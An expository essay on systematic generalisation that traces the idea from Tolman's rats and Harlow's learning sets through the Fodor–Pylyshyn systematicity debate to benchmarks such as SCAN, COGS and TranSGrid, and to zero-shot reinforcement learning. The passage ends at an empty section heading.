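# Systematic Generalisation as a Design Goal: Representations That Support New Tasks Without Relearning

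## Where the design goal comes from

Systematic generalisation is the ability to behave correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a delivery robot that has worked in fifty office buildings and now enters a fifty-first has seen corridors, doors, lifts and reception desks before, but never in this arrangement. It has generalised systematically if it can deliver a parcel to the third floor on its first morning, without its engineers first having to retrain it in the new building for a week. An animal that moves into new territory has much the same problem and usually has less than a week to solve it.

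For more than a century, psychologists have studied how earlier learning helps with new tasks. More recently, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have made this ability a goal. They look for internal representations of the world that let an animal or a machine do most of its learning before it meets a new task.

### Basic concepts

The robot's cameras produce millions of numbers a second, far too many to choose a turn from directly. The robot first computes a much smaller internal code, its *representation* of the situation (something like "corridor, facing north, door two metres ahead"), and bases its decisions on that. In a neural network, whether artificial or made of living cells, the representation is a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern an input produces depends on the *weights*, the strengths of the connections between units, and learning means changing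 them. In *Precis of A Bayesian account of learning algorithms and generalising representations*, Whittington (2021) therefore treats finding suitable weights as the fundamental problem that brains face.

Engineers set a robot's weights using *training data*, here its experience of the fifty buildings, and then measure its performance on *test data* not used in training, here the fifty-first. The choice of test matters because, if building fifty-one has the same floor plan as building twelve, the robot may succeed just by remembering that plan.

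Most of the other terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. A *state* is a description of the current situation that is sufficient for choosing an *action*. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, say ten points for a delivered parcel. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. Since a good action may pay off only later, the theory gives each state a *value*, the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

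$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s) + \gamma\, r(s') + \gamma^2 r(s'') + \cdots\right]$$

Here $s'$ and $s''$ are the states that follow $s$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over what might happen, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps short of a ten-point delivery is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 \approx 7.3$ points, provided that the robot heads straight there and no other reward follows. The mathematician Richard Bellman noticed in the 1950s that the right-hand side contains the left-hand side again, one step later:

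$$v(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi)\, v(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s, \pi)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy $\pi$. A robot that knows these values hardly needs to plan. It steps to whichever neighbouring state has the highest one.

When somebody moves the delivery point, the robot's stored values still refer to the old one. If it has stored nothing else, it must visit the states again and again to correct them. This is *relearning*: changing a system's weights or policy by further training because the task or environment has changed. Relearning is a form of *online learning*, which is learning during the new task from experience of that task, and it takes a lot of that experience. *Learning ahead of time* happens before the system meets a particular task or environment and produces results it can reuse there. The robot can learn ahead of time that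 doors tend to lead to rooms, but not that the post room of building fifty-one is behind the canteen, because that fact is specific to the building. The hope is therefore to limit online learning to facts of this kind, rather than to eliminate it.

### Tolman's rats and Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Edward Tolman made the phrase "cognitive map" famous with a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He argued that a rat learns how the places in a maze are connected, not just a sequence of rewarded turns. Much of his evidence came from latent learning. He and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in 1930 in which hungry rats ran a maze once a day. Some found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer wrong turns. Others found none for ten days and improved only a little. On the eleventh day these rats found food too, and by the next day they made about as few errors as the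 rats that had been fed there from the start.

Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze's layout during the ten days without a food reward, but had lacked a reason to show it. If rats learned correct turns only through reward, they should have learned almost nothing in that time. In 1946, he and two colleagues also reported that when rats found their usual path blocked, their most common choice was a new path running roughly towards the food.

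How much Tolman meant by "map" is open to dispute. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that philosophers and psychologists read later psychology into the 1948 article when they hail it as an early explanation by internal representations. This dispute doesn't change how the rats behaved, but their ability was limited. A latent learner has to explore a maze before it can do well there, though it can then avoid relearning when a reward appears or moves.

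Harry Harlow's work at the University of Wisconsin, published in 1949, is the classic evidence that experience with some problems speeds up the learning of others. Harlow let monkeys choose between two objects, one of which had food under it. After a few trials he replaced the pair with a new one, and he continued this way for 344 problems. A monkey can only guess on its first trial with a new pair, so the second trial is the first that can show learning. Medin (1972) reports in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* that Harlow's monkeys got 52% of second trials right over the first eight problems, barely better than guessing, and more than 90% over the last 112.

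The monkeys could carry over the form of the problem from one pair of objects to the next: one object has food, the other has none, and left or right makes no difference. They still couldn't know in advance which object in a new pair had the food, but a single trial was enough to find out. If the first object they chose had food, they could keep choosing it, and otherwise they could switch. Psychologists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift", a name that Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, connects with Harlow's student Marvin Levine.

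Harlow called the acquired ability a learning set. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had described nearly the same thing in 1942, without data, as a difference between two slopes: how fast a subject improves within one problem, and how that speed rises over a series of problems. *Structure learning in action* makes a similar distinction. The monkeys learn the structure of the task ahead of time, across blocks of trials, so within a block they only have to learn online which of the two objects is rewarded.

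Varied training seems to help build a learning set. Medin describes an experiment by Riopelle in which monkeys had 2,000 training trials on just six discriminations and then, on the usual series of new problems, did about as well as monkeys with no such training. Riopelle and Moon later found that monkeys given only new problems each day did better than monkeys for whom seven of each day's ten problems were repeats. Yet Riopelle also got excellent results from five monkeys after training them on only four objects, in all twelve possible pairings of a correct object with an incorrect one. Many combinations of a few objects were apparently enough, but the result is hard to build on because there were so few monkeys and they had already learned ten other discriminations.

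Medin doubted that the monkeys had grasped anything like a rule. On his account, the feedback from an expected reward is itself a cue, and this cue generalises from one problem to the next, so learning sets need no complex process of abstraction. The monkeys did speed up, but if he is right, a fast second trial is weaker evidence for knowledge of structure than it seems.

Researchers also tried, with little success, to rank species by how quickly they form learning sets. Thomas recounts that rhesus monkeys reached 85% correct on the second trial after 400 problems, while rats reached 60% after 1,800. J. M. Warren, who had started the comparison, later abandoned it because the rats' scores might reflect poor eyesight as easily as poor learning. When Bailey and Thomas had rats choose between scented balls, three rats averaged 81% on second trials over problems 16 to 60. How quickly an animal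 solves a new problem evidently depends on how well its representation of the situation captures the relevant difference, as well as on how much it has practised.

### The goal as stated in 2022

The goal in its present form comes from *How to build a cognitive map* (Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues, 2022), a review of models of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, brain regions important for navigation and memory. It circulated as a preprint in February 2022 and appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* that October. The review cites Tolman's maps and Harlow's learning sets as forerunners. It argues that a cognitive map has to enable new behaviour when new challenges come up, and that the animal has to be able to build one as fast as possible for any new world. The aim is therefore to "learn as much as possible ahead of time" and keep online learning and computation to a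 minimum.

It is easy to reduce either learning or computation by increasing the other. The robot could store the right turn for every junction and destination. It would compute almost nothing, but would have to relearn whenever a corridor closed. It could instead store only which places are adjacent and search through them for each errand. If a corridor closed, it would only need to delete one link, but every errand would require a long search. Classic "model-free" reinforcement learning, which learns values without learning how states relate, has the relearning problem, while planning by tree search, which tries out chains of possible moves, requires the long searches. Whittington and his co-authors want a representation that avoids both problems, and they describe a central goal of cognitive maps as "solving problems in representation, not by exhaustive computation".

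Part of designing a state representation is deciding what to leave out. A driver needs to know the curve of the road, the angle of the steering wheel, the road signs and the positions of other cars. The colour of the driver's own car is irrelevant, and if the state included it, someone who had learned in a red car might have to start again in a black one. Each irrelevant yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of states to learn, so ten of them turn each useful state into 1,024.

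The remaining task is to choose how to represent the information that is left, and the review makes most of its argument through one example. Suppose a building is a regular grid of rooms with open doors between neighbours. The robot could give each room an arbitrary label, such as A, B or C, and store a list of which rooms adjoin which, or it could give each room a pair of coordinates. Both codes identify every room.

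Now the robot needs the shortest way to room Q. The label "Q" doesn't indicate where the room is, so the robot looks up the neighbours of its present room, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds Q. Matrices express the same search. Let the vector $v$ have a 1 for the present room and 0 for all others, and let $T_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from room $j$ to room $i$ in one step. Then $Tv$ gives the probability of being in each room after one step, and $T^2v$ gives it after two. The length of the shortest route is the smallest $n$ for which $T^n v$ has a non-zero entry for Q. If Q is seven steps away on a large open grid, the search covers all 85 rooms within six steps of the robot before it reaches Q.

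With coordinates, the robot subtracts. If it stands at (5, 2) and Q is at (8, 6), the difference is

$$(8, 6) - (5, 2) = (3, 4),$$

three rooms east and four north. Any ordering of those seven moves is a shortest route. The codes part company again when the building gets an extension. A new room needs a new label, plus a stored link to each of its neighbours. In coordinates the room at (9, 6) has its name before the builders arrive, and its position relative to every other room follows by subtraction.

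Whittington, McCaffary and their two co-authors compare the labels to place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, and the coordinates to grid cells, entorhinal neurons that fire in a regular pattern repeated across space. The published version also puts the point in general terms. If $f(s)$ is the value of a state $s$, or the action to take in it, new behaviour requires a change in $f$ or $s$. Changing $f$ is slow if the system does it by training and takes a lot of computation if it does it by planning, whereas a system can change $s$ quickly. For the robot with coordinates, $f$ is "move along the difference between here and there", which can stay the same in all fifty-one buildings while only the input numbers change. Other models in the review shift computation from $f$ into the representation in different ways. They include the successor representation, which codes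 each state by the future visits expected from it, and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which keeps the layout of a place separate from its contents.

The subtraction takes so little computation because the example is simple. If there were a wall between (5, 2) and (8, 6), the vector (3, 4) would still give the right direction, but the robot might need a detour that subtraction alone would not find. A coordinate code of this sort also relies on each action having the same consequences everywhere, as when "east" means the same thing in every room. An arbitrary network of links may have no such actions, and then no method is better than following the links one by one. Whittington and McCaffary also suggest that an animal that solves one task repeatedly does better with a code tailored to that task, and that reusable pieces are more useful when tasks change often.

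A brain or network also has to learn a good code before it can reuse it. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) notes that models of cognitive maps usually learn their structure with backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial networks, or with expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure. It remains unclear how a brain learns reusable structure step by step during ordinary activity. The paper's model does this with simple local learning rules, so far in a small grid world.

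### The name of the goal

The term "systematic generalisation" comes from machine learning, and the neuroscientists behind the 2022 statement have used it only intermittently. In his 2021 thesis summary, Whittington called learning to "systematically generalise" the key to adaptive behaviour, because learning takes time. He described it as having knowledge that one can recombine flexibly to understand any world. In the preprint of the review, Whittington and colleagues used the term for the second of their two requirements, building a map for a new world as fast as possible. They credited it to the machine-learning literature, citing Bahdanau and colleagues, and summarised the aim as "learning so that you do not have to learn". The published version keeps the aim but drops the term. It mainly discusses generalisation, the transfer of knowledge between situations, and composition, in which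 an animal understands an unfamiliar room by combining pieces it already has, such as flat open space and walls that can stand anywhere.

Composition is a closer match than speed to the idea of new combinations of familiar parts. Speed alone is a poor match because a robot could map a new building in minutes without recombining anything, if the building resembled one it knew. Machine learning's use of the word "systematic" goes back to an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988 over whether neural networks can explain the systematic character of thought.

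## What systematic generalisation means

A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used pairs of thoughts like these to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They called such abilities *systematic*, because the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Unlike a native speaker, a tourist with a phrase book can memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because any entry can be learned without the rest.

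### The argument of 1988

The target was connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple, neuron-like units. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think only one of the two thoughts about John and Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals: if one can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it can also learn to choose the picture in which the triangle is larger.
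2. Systematic thought requires representations with parts. If the two thoughts about John and Mary consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part means the same in both, then anyone who can form one can form the other. If each thought were a single unstructured sign, the connection would be a coincidence.
3. Connectionist networks have no such parts. Their units excite and inhibit one another, but no unit is a component of another in the way that "Mary" is a component of a sentence.
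4. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where it represents the world.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might be the hardware for a mind that works with symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If their networks can't explain systematic thought, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If the networks explain it by implementing a "language of thought", an inner system of symbols with its own grammar, connectionists have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

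The main reply attacks the third premise. That premise is true of a network with one unit per concept, because such a network represents "John loves Mary" by activating the units for John, loving and Mary, which are also the units for "Mary loves John". But most connectionists use distributed codes, in which a concept is a pattern over many units and the pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, pointed out that the 1988 argument hardly dealt with such codes. The argument was also too broad, because it applied equally to networks that implement a symbol-processing machine, and everyone agreed that those networks could represent structured thoughts.

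Chalmers supported his reply with an experiment on 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts. One network learned to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units. A second network learned from 75 of the pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive, without first unpacking it into words. It got all 50 remaining sentences right, and a network for the reverse direction did equally well. The perfect score is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. Chalmers also conceded that people don't need more than half of the possible sentences to learn the passive. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a network can only use structure by extracting explicit symbols.

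Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already answered replies of this kind in 1990. They argued that a connectionist has to explain why thought *must* be systematic, not just build a network that happens to be, since the same kind of network could just as well link the thought that John loves Mary to some unrelated thought. Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought the question was whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of that yet. A year later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found it generally unclear whether the published models met the challenge. Engineers have a similar need for reliability, because they can't count on a training method to prepare a robot for a new building if it produces a systematic network on one run and an unsystematic one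 on the next.

### A grid of twelve commands

Machine-learning researchers study systematic generalisation by deciding which combinations a system meets in training. Suppose the delivery robot takes two-word commands made from three verbs and four objects, twelve commands in all. Its engineers train it on eight and keep four for the test:

| | box | chair | cup | trolley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | training | training | test | training |
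| push | training | test | training | training |
| clean | test | training | training | test |

Every verb and every object appears in training, but the command "fetch cup" does not. The robot generalises systematically if it carries out all four test commands correctly the first time it receives them.

In set notation, let $V$ be the set of verbs and $O$ the set of objects, so that $V \times O$ contains all twelve commands. The training set $T \subset V \times O$ has to cover every part:

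$$\forall v \in V\ \exists o \in O : (v,o) \in T, \qquad \forall o \in O\ \exists v \in V : (v,o) \in T.$$

The test set contains the remaining cells,

$$U = (V \times O) \setminus T, \qquad U \neq \varnothing.$$

The robot generalises systematically when its behaviour $g(v,o)$ matches the correct behaviour $f(v,o)$ for every command $(v,o)$ in $U$. Researchers usually report the percentage of commands in $U$ for which the two match.

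Published definitions share a main idea but differ in detail. Keysers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, also want the parts to be about as common in the test as in training. A system that has trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" might have to answer "Who produced Inception?" *Dyna-bAbI* (2021), which uses short synthetic stories with questions, applies the idea to whole tasks. If training task $i$ requires the set of skills $C_i$, the test requires the union of these sets, which must differ from each of them. For example, one training task might require tracking objects and another working out whom "he" refers to, while the test requires both.

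Covering every part doesn't guarantee that the training data settle the test answers. Suppose the robot has to predict how long each command will take, and the time is always a number of seconds for the verb plus a number for the object. If "fetch box" takes 30 seconds, "push cup" 35 and "push box" 40, then "fetch cup" must take

$$30 + 35 - 40 = 25 \text{ seconds}.$$

Four training commands would be enough to cover every verb and object: "fetch box", "push chair", "clean cup" and "clean trolley". But the robot could then subtract ten seconds from its estimate for "box" and add ten to its estimate for "fetch". It would still match every training example, but its prediction for "fetch chair" would rise by ten seconds. At least six well-chosen commands are needed to determine the times for all twelve. Even then, the calculation assumes that each command's time is the sum of a time for its verb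 and a time for its object. Without some assumption of this kind, no amount of data about the other cells can determine the time for an empty one.

### Related abilities

In ordinary generalisation, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, as when a robot that has practised "fetch box" many times hears it in a new voice. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, defines systematic generalisation as the case where the test combinations have zero probability in training: a model trains on blue rectangles and green triangles, then has to recognise blue triangles. Some tests fall between the two. If engineers choose which combinations to leave out of a large grid at random, each test command is strictly new, but training will include many similar commands. The test is much harder if they leave a deliberate gap, such as omitting nearly every command that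 involves "fetch".

Generalisation to longer inputs is called *productivity*. For example, a robot that has only practised one command at a time might receive five in a row. Longer inputs often contain new combinations too, but an input can contain a new combination without being longer, as with "fetch cup".

Robustness concerns changes in the statistics of the input. Echoes in the corridor might distort the commands, or the office might start to order cups ten times as often, but neither change creates a new combination. Transfer learning uses earlier training to shorten later training, so it allows practice on the new task. If the robot needs a hundred examples of "repair chair" instead of a thousand, its earlier learning has transferred. Systematic generalisation in the grid is zero-shot, so the robot gets no training on the test commands.

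Compositionality is easy to confuse with all this, because machine-learning papers often say "compositional generalisation" where others say "systematic". In linguistics, it is a property of a language: the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The logician Richard Montague made this precise in 1970. If $F$ combines two expressions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $m$ gives the meaning of an expression, there must be an operation $G$ on meanings such that

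$$m(F(\alpha,\beta)) = G(m(\alpha), m(\beta)).$$

The robot's command language can satisfy this equation even if the robot has only memorised eight commands and fails the other four. Representations can also be compositional, which is the property that interested Fodor and Pylyshyn. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes et al., 2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, notes that compositional generalisation has a clear mathematical definition but is hard to pin down empirically. SCAN, the test that brought the subject back into machine learning, illustrates the difficulty.

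### The SCAN experiment

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN as a small artificial language of navigation commands. A network receives a command and has to produce the matching sequence of actions. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, none longer than nine words:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
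| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| walk after run | RUN WALK |

"Walk", "run" and "look" behave exactly like "jump", so the rules are easy to state. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and were then the standard choice for translation. One recurrent network encoded the command as a list of numbers, and another produced actions from that list. They tried 180 designs, trained each five times and gave every network 100,000 training trials. The best results varied enormously with the way they divided the commands:

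| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All those requiring up to 22 actions | Those requiring 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks needed far fewer than 80% of the commands to do well on a random split. The design with the best overall record got about 5% of new commands right after training on 1% of the language, 54% after 2% and 93% after 4%. However, the test commands were not very different from the training commands. Even when the networks trained on only 2% of the language, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in the training set, on its own or inside a longer command, eight times on average.

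On longer sequences, the networks failed on almost all but the shortest test items, partly because they ended their output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it was only 22.8% on sequences of 48 actions.

The gap between the results for "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative finding. In both cases, the network saw the command only by itself, in about a tenth of all training trials, and then had to use it in combinations. But the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice at producing it in different places, whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". The network's internal codes reflected this difference. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the codes for "run" and "look" had a similarity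 of 0.73, while the closest training command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had learned what "twice" does to "run" and "look", but it had no basis in its representation for treating "jump" as the same kind of word.

Even the network's success with "turn left" was odd. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", although a person who understood the longer command would presumably understand the shorter one.

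To test whether the network just had too little evidence that "jump" works like "walk", Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. The network learned the pattern gradually, from examples, whereas someone who understands "twice" needs no examples of "jump twice". In a small follow-up on English-to-French translation, a network trained on a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" correctly translated only one of eight similar sentences with "daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

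Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks of the time couldn't extract rules such as "to translate *x twice*, translate *x* and repeat it". Later networks and training methods do far better on SCAN, so the original scores are now of historical interest. Researchers still disagree about what such a test measures.

### Parts and exposure

Whether a task combines familiar parts in a new way depends on what counts as a part. In COGS, a benchmark in which networks turn English sentences into logical formulas, the training set includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test set includes "The pizza in the oven burned". Phrases with "on" or "in" appear only after the verb in training, but the test sentence has one before the verb. If the parts are words and types of phrase, the test uses familiar parts in a new arrangement. If "noun phrase as subject" and "noun phrase as object" are separate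 parts, the training set doesn't contain everything the test needs.

In 1994, the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed a scale of systematicity. A system with *weak* systematicity can handle new combinations as long as each word is in a position where it has occurred before. *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to clauses embedded in other clauses. With *strong* systematicity, a system can also use words in positions where they have never occurred. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, apply the scale to existing tests. They suspect that SCAN's random split requires only weak systematicity, while the "jump" split aims at the strong kind without embedded clauses. On this scale, the robot's grid tests only weak systematicity, since "cup" is always the second word. Images are harder to classify because no agreed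 grammar of pictures defines what a position is.

The definition also doesn't specify how much exposure each part needs. One occurrence satisfies it, but "jump" occurred alone in thousands of trials and the networks still failed. Variety seems to matter more than repetition. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on versions of COGS. When they added 60% more sentences of the kinds already there, accuracy on sentences with subjects like "the pizza in the oven" stayed at about 2%. When they added other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a dog eating a bone", plurals, and phrases with adjectives or relative clauses, accuracy rose to 69%. Also adding new verb tenses and two artificial kinds of phrase raised it to 92%, although the tested combination never appeared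 in training.

They found the same pattern in a modified SCAN. With no extra verbs, their transformers almost never used "jump" correctly in longer commands. With 90 invented verbs that behave like "walk", average accuracy reached 93% in one version of the data. The invented verbs add no new information about "jump", but they make a general category of verbs more useful than treating three or four words separately.

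This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models that rely mainly on pattern matching can't reliably go beyond swapping fragments that produce identical results in the same contexts. "Jump" and "walk" never produce identical results, so either the transformers with 90 extra verbs were doing more than matching patterns in this sense, or 93% doesn't count as reliable.

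### Fair tests and exceptions

A test of generalisation is unfair if the training data are compatible with several answers. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a formal criterion of fairness. They imagine a simple learner that works through an expression step by step and keeps a table for each operation, recording every input the operation received in training and the output it produced. A training set is fair if this learner can solve the whole task using these tables.

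Their small example uses true and false, the operators "not" and "if ... then", and an operator that leaves a truth value unchanged. There are eight sentences of the form "if true, then not false", and four well-chosen ones are enough for training. Together, those four cover "if ... then" with all four pairs of truth values, and each of the other operators with both truth values. The learner can then evaluate "if true, then not true" because it has learned that "not true" is false and that "if true, then false" is false. This works because "if ... then" receives only truth values and doesn't depend on which words produced them.

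Geiger and colleagues built datasets that were fair in this sense for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and standard networks still failed on them. The only models that did well processed the two sentences together, aligned part by part, and even these made mistakes.

But the criterion is demanding. If the verb is the operation in the robot's grid and the object is its input, the criterion requires a table entry for every cell, so all twelve commands must be in training and none is left to test. If the inputs to "twice" in SCAN are action sequences, the "jump" split is also unfair, because the training data contain no example of "twice" applied to JUMP. Lake and Baroni judged the split fair because the training data show what "twice" does to many other commands, and the network should apply the same rule to a new one.

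Moisio and colleagues agree with them on the general point. They argue that the criterion is sufficient for a fair test but not necessary, since people readily understand sentences whose subject has a structure they have never encountered. In their COGS experiments, networks passed a supposedly unfair test once the training data had more variety, which supports this argument. A learner's assumptions affect what it can infer from a training set, as with the robot's travel times. A lookup table assumes almost nothing beyond the order of the steps, so its training data must cover almost every case. A claim about whether a test is fair should therefore state which assumptions a good learner may make.

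Exceptions also cause trouble, because a learner can make all the right assumptions and still get them wrong. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help with "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw idioms as support for their view, because the words in an idiom don't have their usual meanings and understanding it doesn't carry over to "the man kicked over the bucket". They also thought that many apparent exceptions are regular. For example, they took "good" in both "good book" and "good rest" to mean something like "answers to our interest in such things", where our interest is in reading the book and being refreshed by the rest.

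In the grid, an idiom is a cell that $f$ fills differently from what its row and column would suggest. If it is in the test set, no recombination of parts can produce the right answer, so the test measures luck or outside knowledge. It is sensible either to put the idiom in training, as a part of its own, or to leave it out. The experimenter has to decide this beforehand. Otherwise they may be tempted to call every failure an exception, or to defend the idea of a compositional language against any evidence by redefining the parts. Vegner and colleagues cite linguists who similarly complain that, without a theory of syntax and meaning, the principle of compositionality can become trivial.

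### What a test score measures

All the tests so far judge a system by its answers. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, and Vegner and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for claiming to address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with evidence about behaviour alone. The difference between behaviour and representation also matters for the design goal, because engineers want a representation that will be useful in situations they haven't tested.

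A good score implies little if a system can get it by a shortcut, and other researchers have found simple tricks that do well on SCAN without any systematic representation. Success is better evidence if a test rules out shortcuts, though Vegner and colleagues still want researchers to look inside the network. Failure is also ambiguous, because a network may lack the right representation or have one that another component fails to use. In one experiment that Vegner and colleagues describe, Kobayashi and colleagues could read the relevant hidden variables from a transformer's activity, yet it failed on new combinations until they added a second network that received those variables directly. Conversely, networks did much better on COGS after researchers changed only the format of its logical formulas, not their meanings.

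A further problem with large language models is that nobody outside the developer, and often nobody inside, can say which cells of the grid were empty in training. Pretrained language models have no trouble with "the pizza in the oven burned", but their training data contains countless subjects of that form. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest confining strong claims to models whose training data the researchers control. They also propose tracking how data requirements grow. If a command has four slots with ten possible words in each, there are 40 parts and 10,000 combinations. Data requirements should grow with the number of parts for a systematic learner and with the number of combinations for an unsystematic one.

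Researchers also disagree about how to measure the difficulty of a test. Keysers and colleagues measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the training and test sets differ in the frequencies of their parts and how much they differ in the frequencies of combinations. They keep the first difference small and the second large, and found that accuracy fell sharply as the second grew. In Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments, accuracy rose as the second difference grew, with a correlation of about 0.95. Adding dozens of new verbs makes the training set less like the test set, but also teaches the network what verbs have in common. The size of the difference is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself, because the content of the training set also matters.

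More recently, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that the tests are too simple. First, in many tests the parts hardly interact, so the result of a combination is little more than the results of its parts. Second, many tests equate systematic generalisation with success on longer sequences. Third, the input usually states what to do, as "jump twice" does, whereas a person often knows only the desired result and has to find the actions.

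In their alternative, TranSGrid, a system has to turn a six-by-six board of digits into a target board using ten kinds of action, such as shifting a row, swapping neighbouring columns or rotating a block of four digits. Later actions can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples with solutions of up to nine actions. The largest solved 79.6% of new boards generated in the same way as its training data, but 55.3% of boards the team had built to include many interacting actions, and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap was also large for solutions of nine actions or fewer, so length alone can't explain it.

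To find the cause, Qi and colleagues removed the difficulties one at a time. When the actions affected separate areas of the board, the largest model's score rose from 55.3% to 78.4%, roughly its level on ordinary new boards. When they supplied all the correct actions except the last, it rose only to 65.3%. They describe this recovery as nearly complete too, but that holds only if the model may propose eight answers and gets credit for any correct one. The evidence about interacting parts is therefore stronger.

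TranSGrid also mixes abilities that the grid of commands keeps separate. A system might know exactly what each action does in every combination and still fail to find the right sequence among billions. A low score doesn't show whether the system failed at this search or at recombining familiar parts.

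## What counts as a new task and what counts as relearning

A claim that a system handles new tasks without relearning is incomplete unless it specifies what changed and how the system responded. "Fetch cup" is a new task for the delivery robot only because the two words have never occurred together before. The robot would also face something new if its parcels had to go to a different room, if it moved to another building or if its wheels began to slip. Each of these changes would leave a different part of its earlier learning intact. The response needs to be specified because a robot that delivers its first parcel immediately can end up with the same score as one that delivers it after a night of retraining.

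### What can change

| What changes | Example for the robot | What the robot can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Parcels now go to the canteen, not the post room | The floor plan and its knowledge of how it moves |
| The sensory surroundings | Decorators repaint the blue corridors grey | The floor plan, its movements and its goals |
| The arrangement of known parts | The robot enters building fifty-one | Its knowledge of corridors, doors and lifts |
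| The rules by which actions have effects | A waxed floor makes its wheels slip | The floor plan and its goals |
| The parts themselves | The entrance has a revolving door, the robot's first | Whatever doesn't involve the door |

Changes lower in the table tend to make more of the earlier learning useless, but the order is approximate. For example, a slightly slippery floor may cause less trouble than a power cut that leaves the cameras in the dark.

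Reinforcement-learning researchers often describe such changes with a single variable, the *context*. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context $c$ determines the reward $R(s,c)$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a,c)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, the probabilities of the starting states, and what the system observes in each state. The context stays fixed during an episode (one run from start to finish) but can change between episodes. Researchers train on one set of contexts and test on another. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the number from which the program generates a level. Researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range.

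A new delivery point changes $R$, and fresh paint changes the observations. A new floor plan and a waxed floor both change $P$, so the notation doesn't distinguish them, though they pose different problems for the robot. In building fifty-one, driving forward still moves the robot forward but takes it to different places, while on the waxed floor, driving forward may not move it forward at all. The survey also assumes that the available actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover a robot that has just been given an arm. Systematic generalisation mainly concerns new arrangements of familiar parts, and a reward can be one too, as "fetch cup" is.

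The size of a change matters as well as its type. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained simulated robots at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual mass and damping (a resistance to motion), then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. Both tests change the effects of actions, but the robots can handle the first by interpolating between the training conditions, while the second is outside the training range.

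### What the system may do in response

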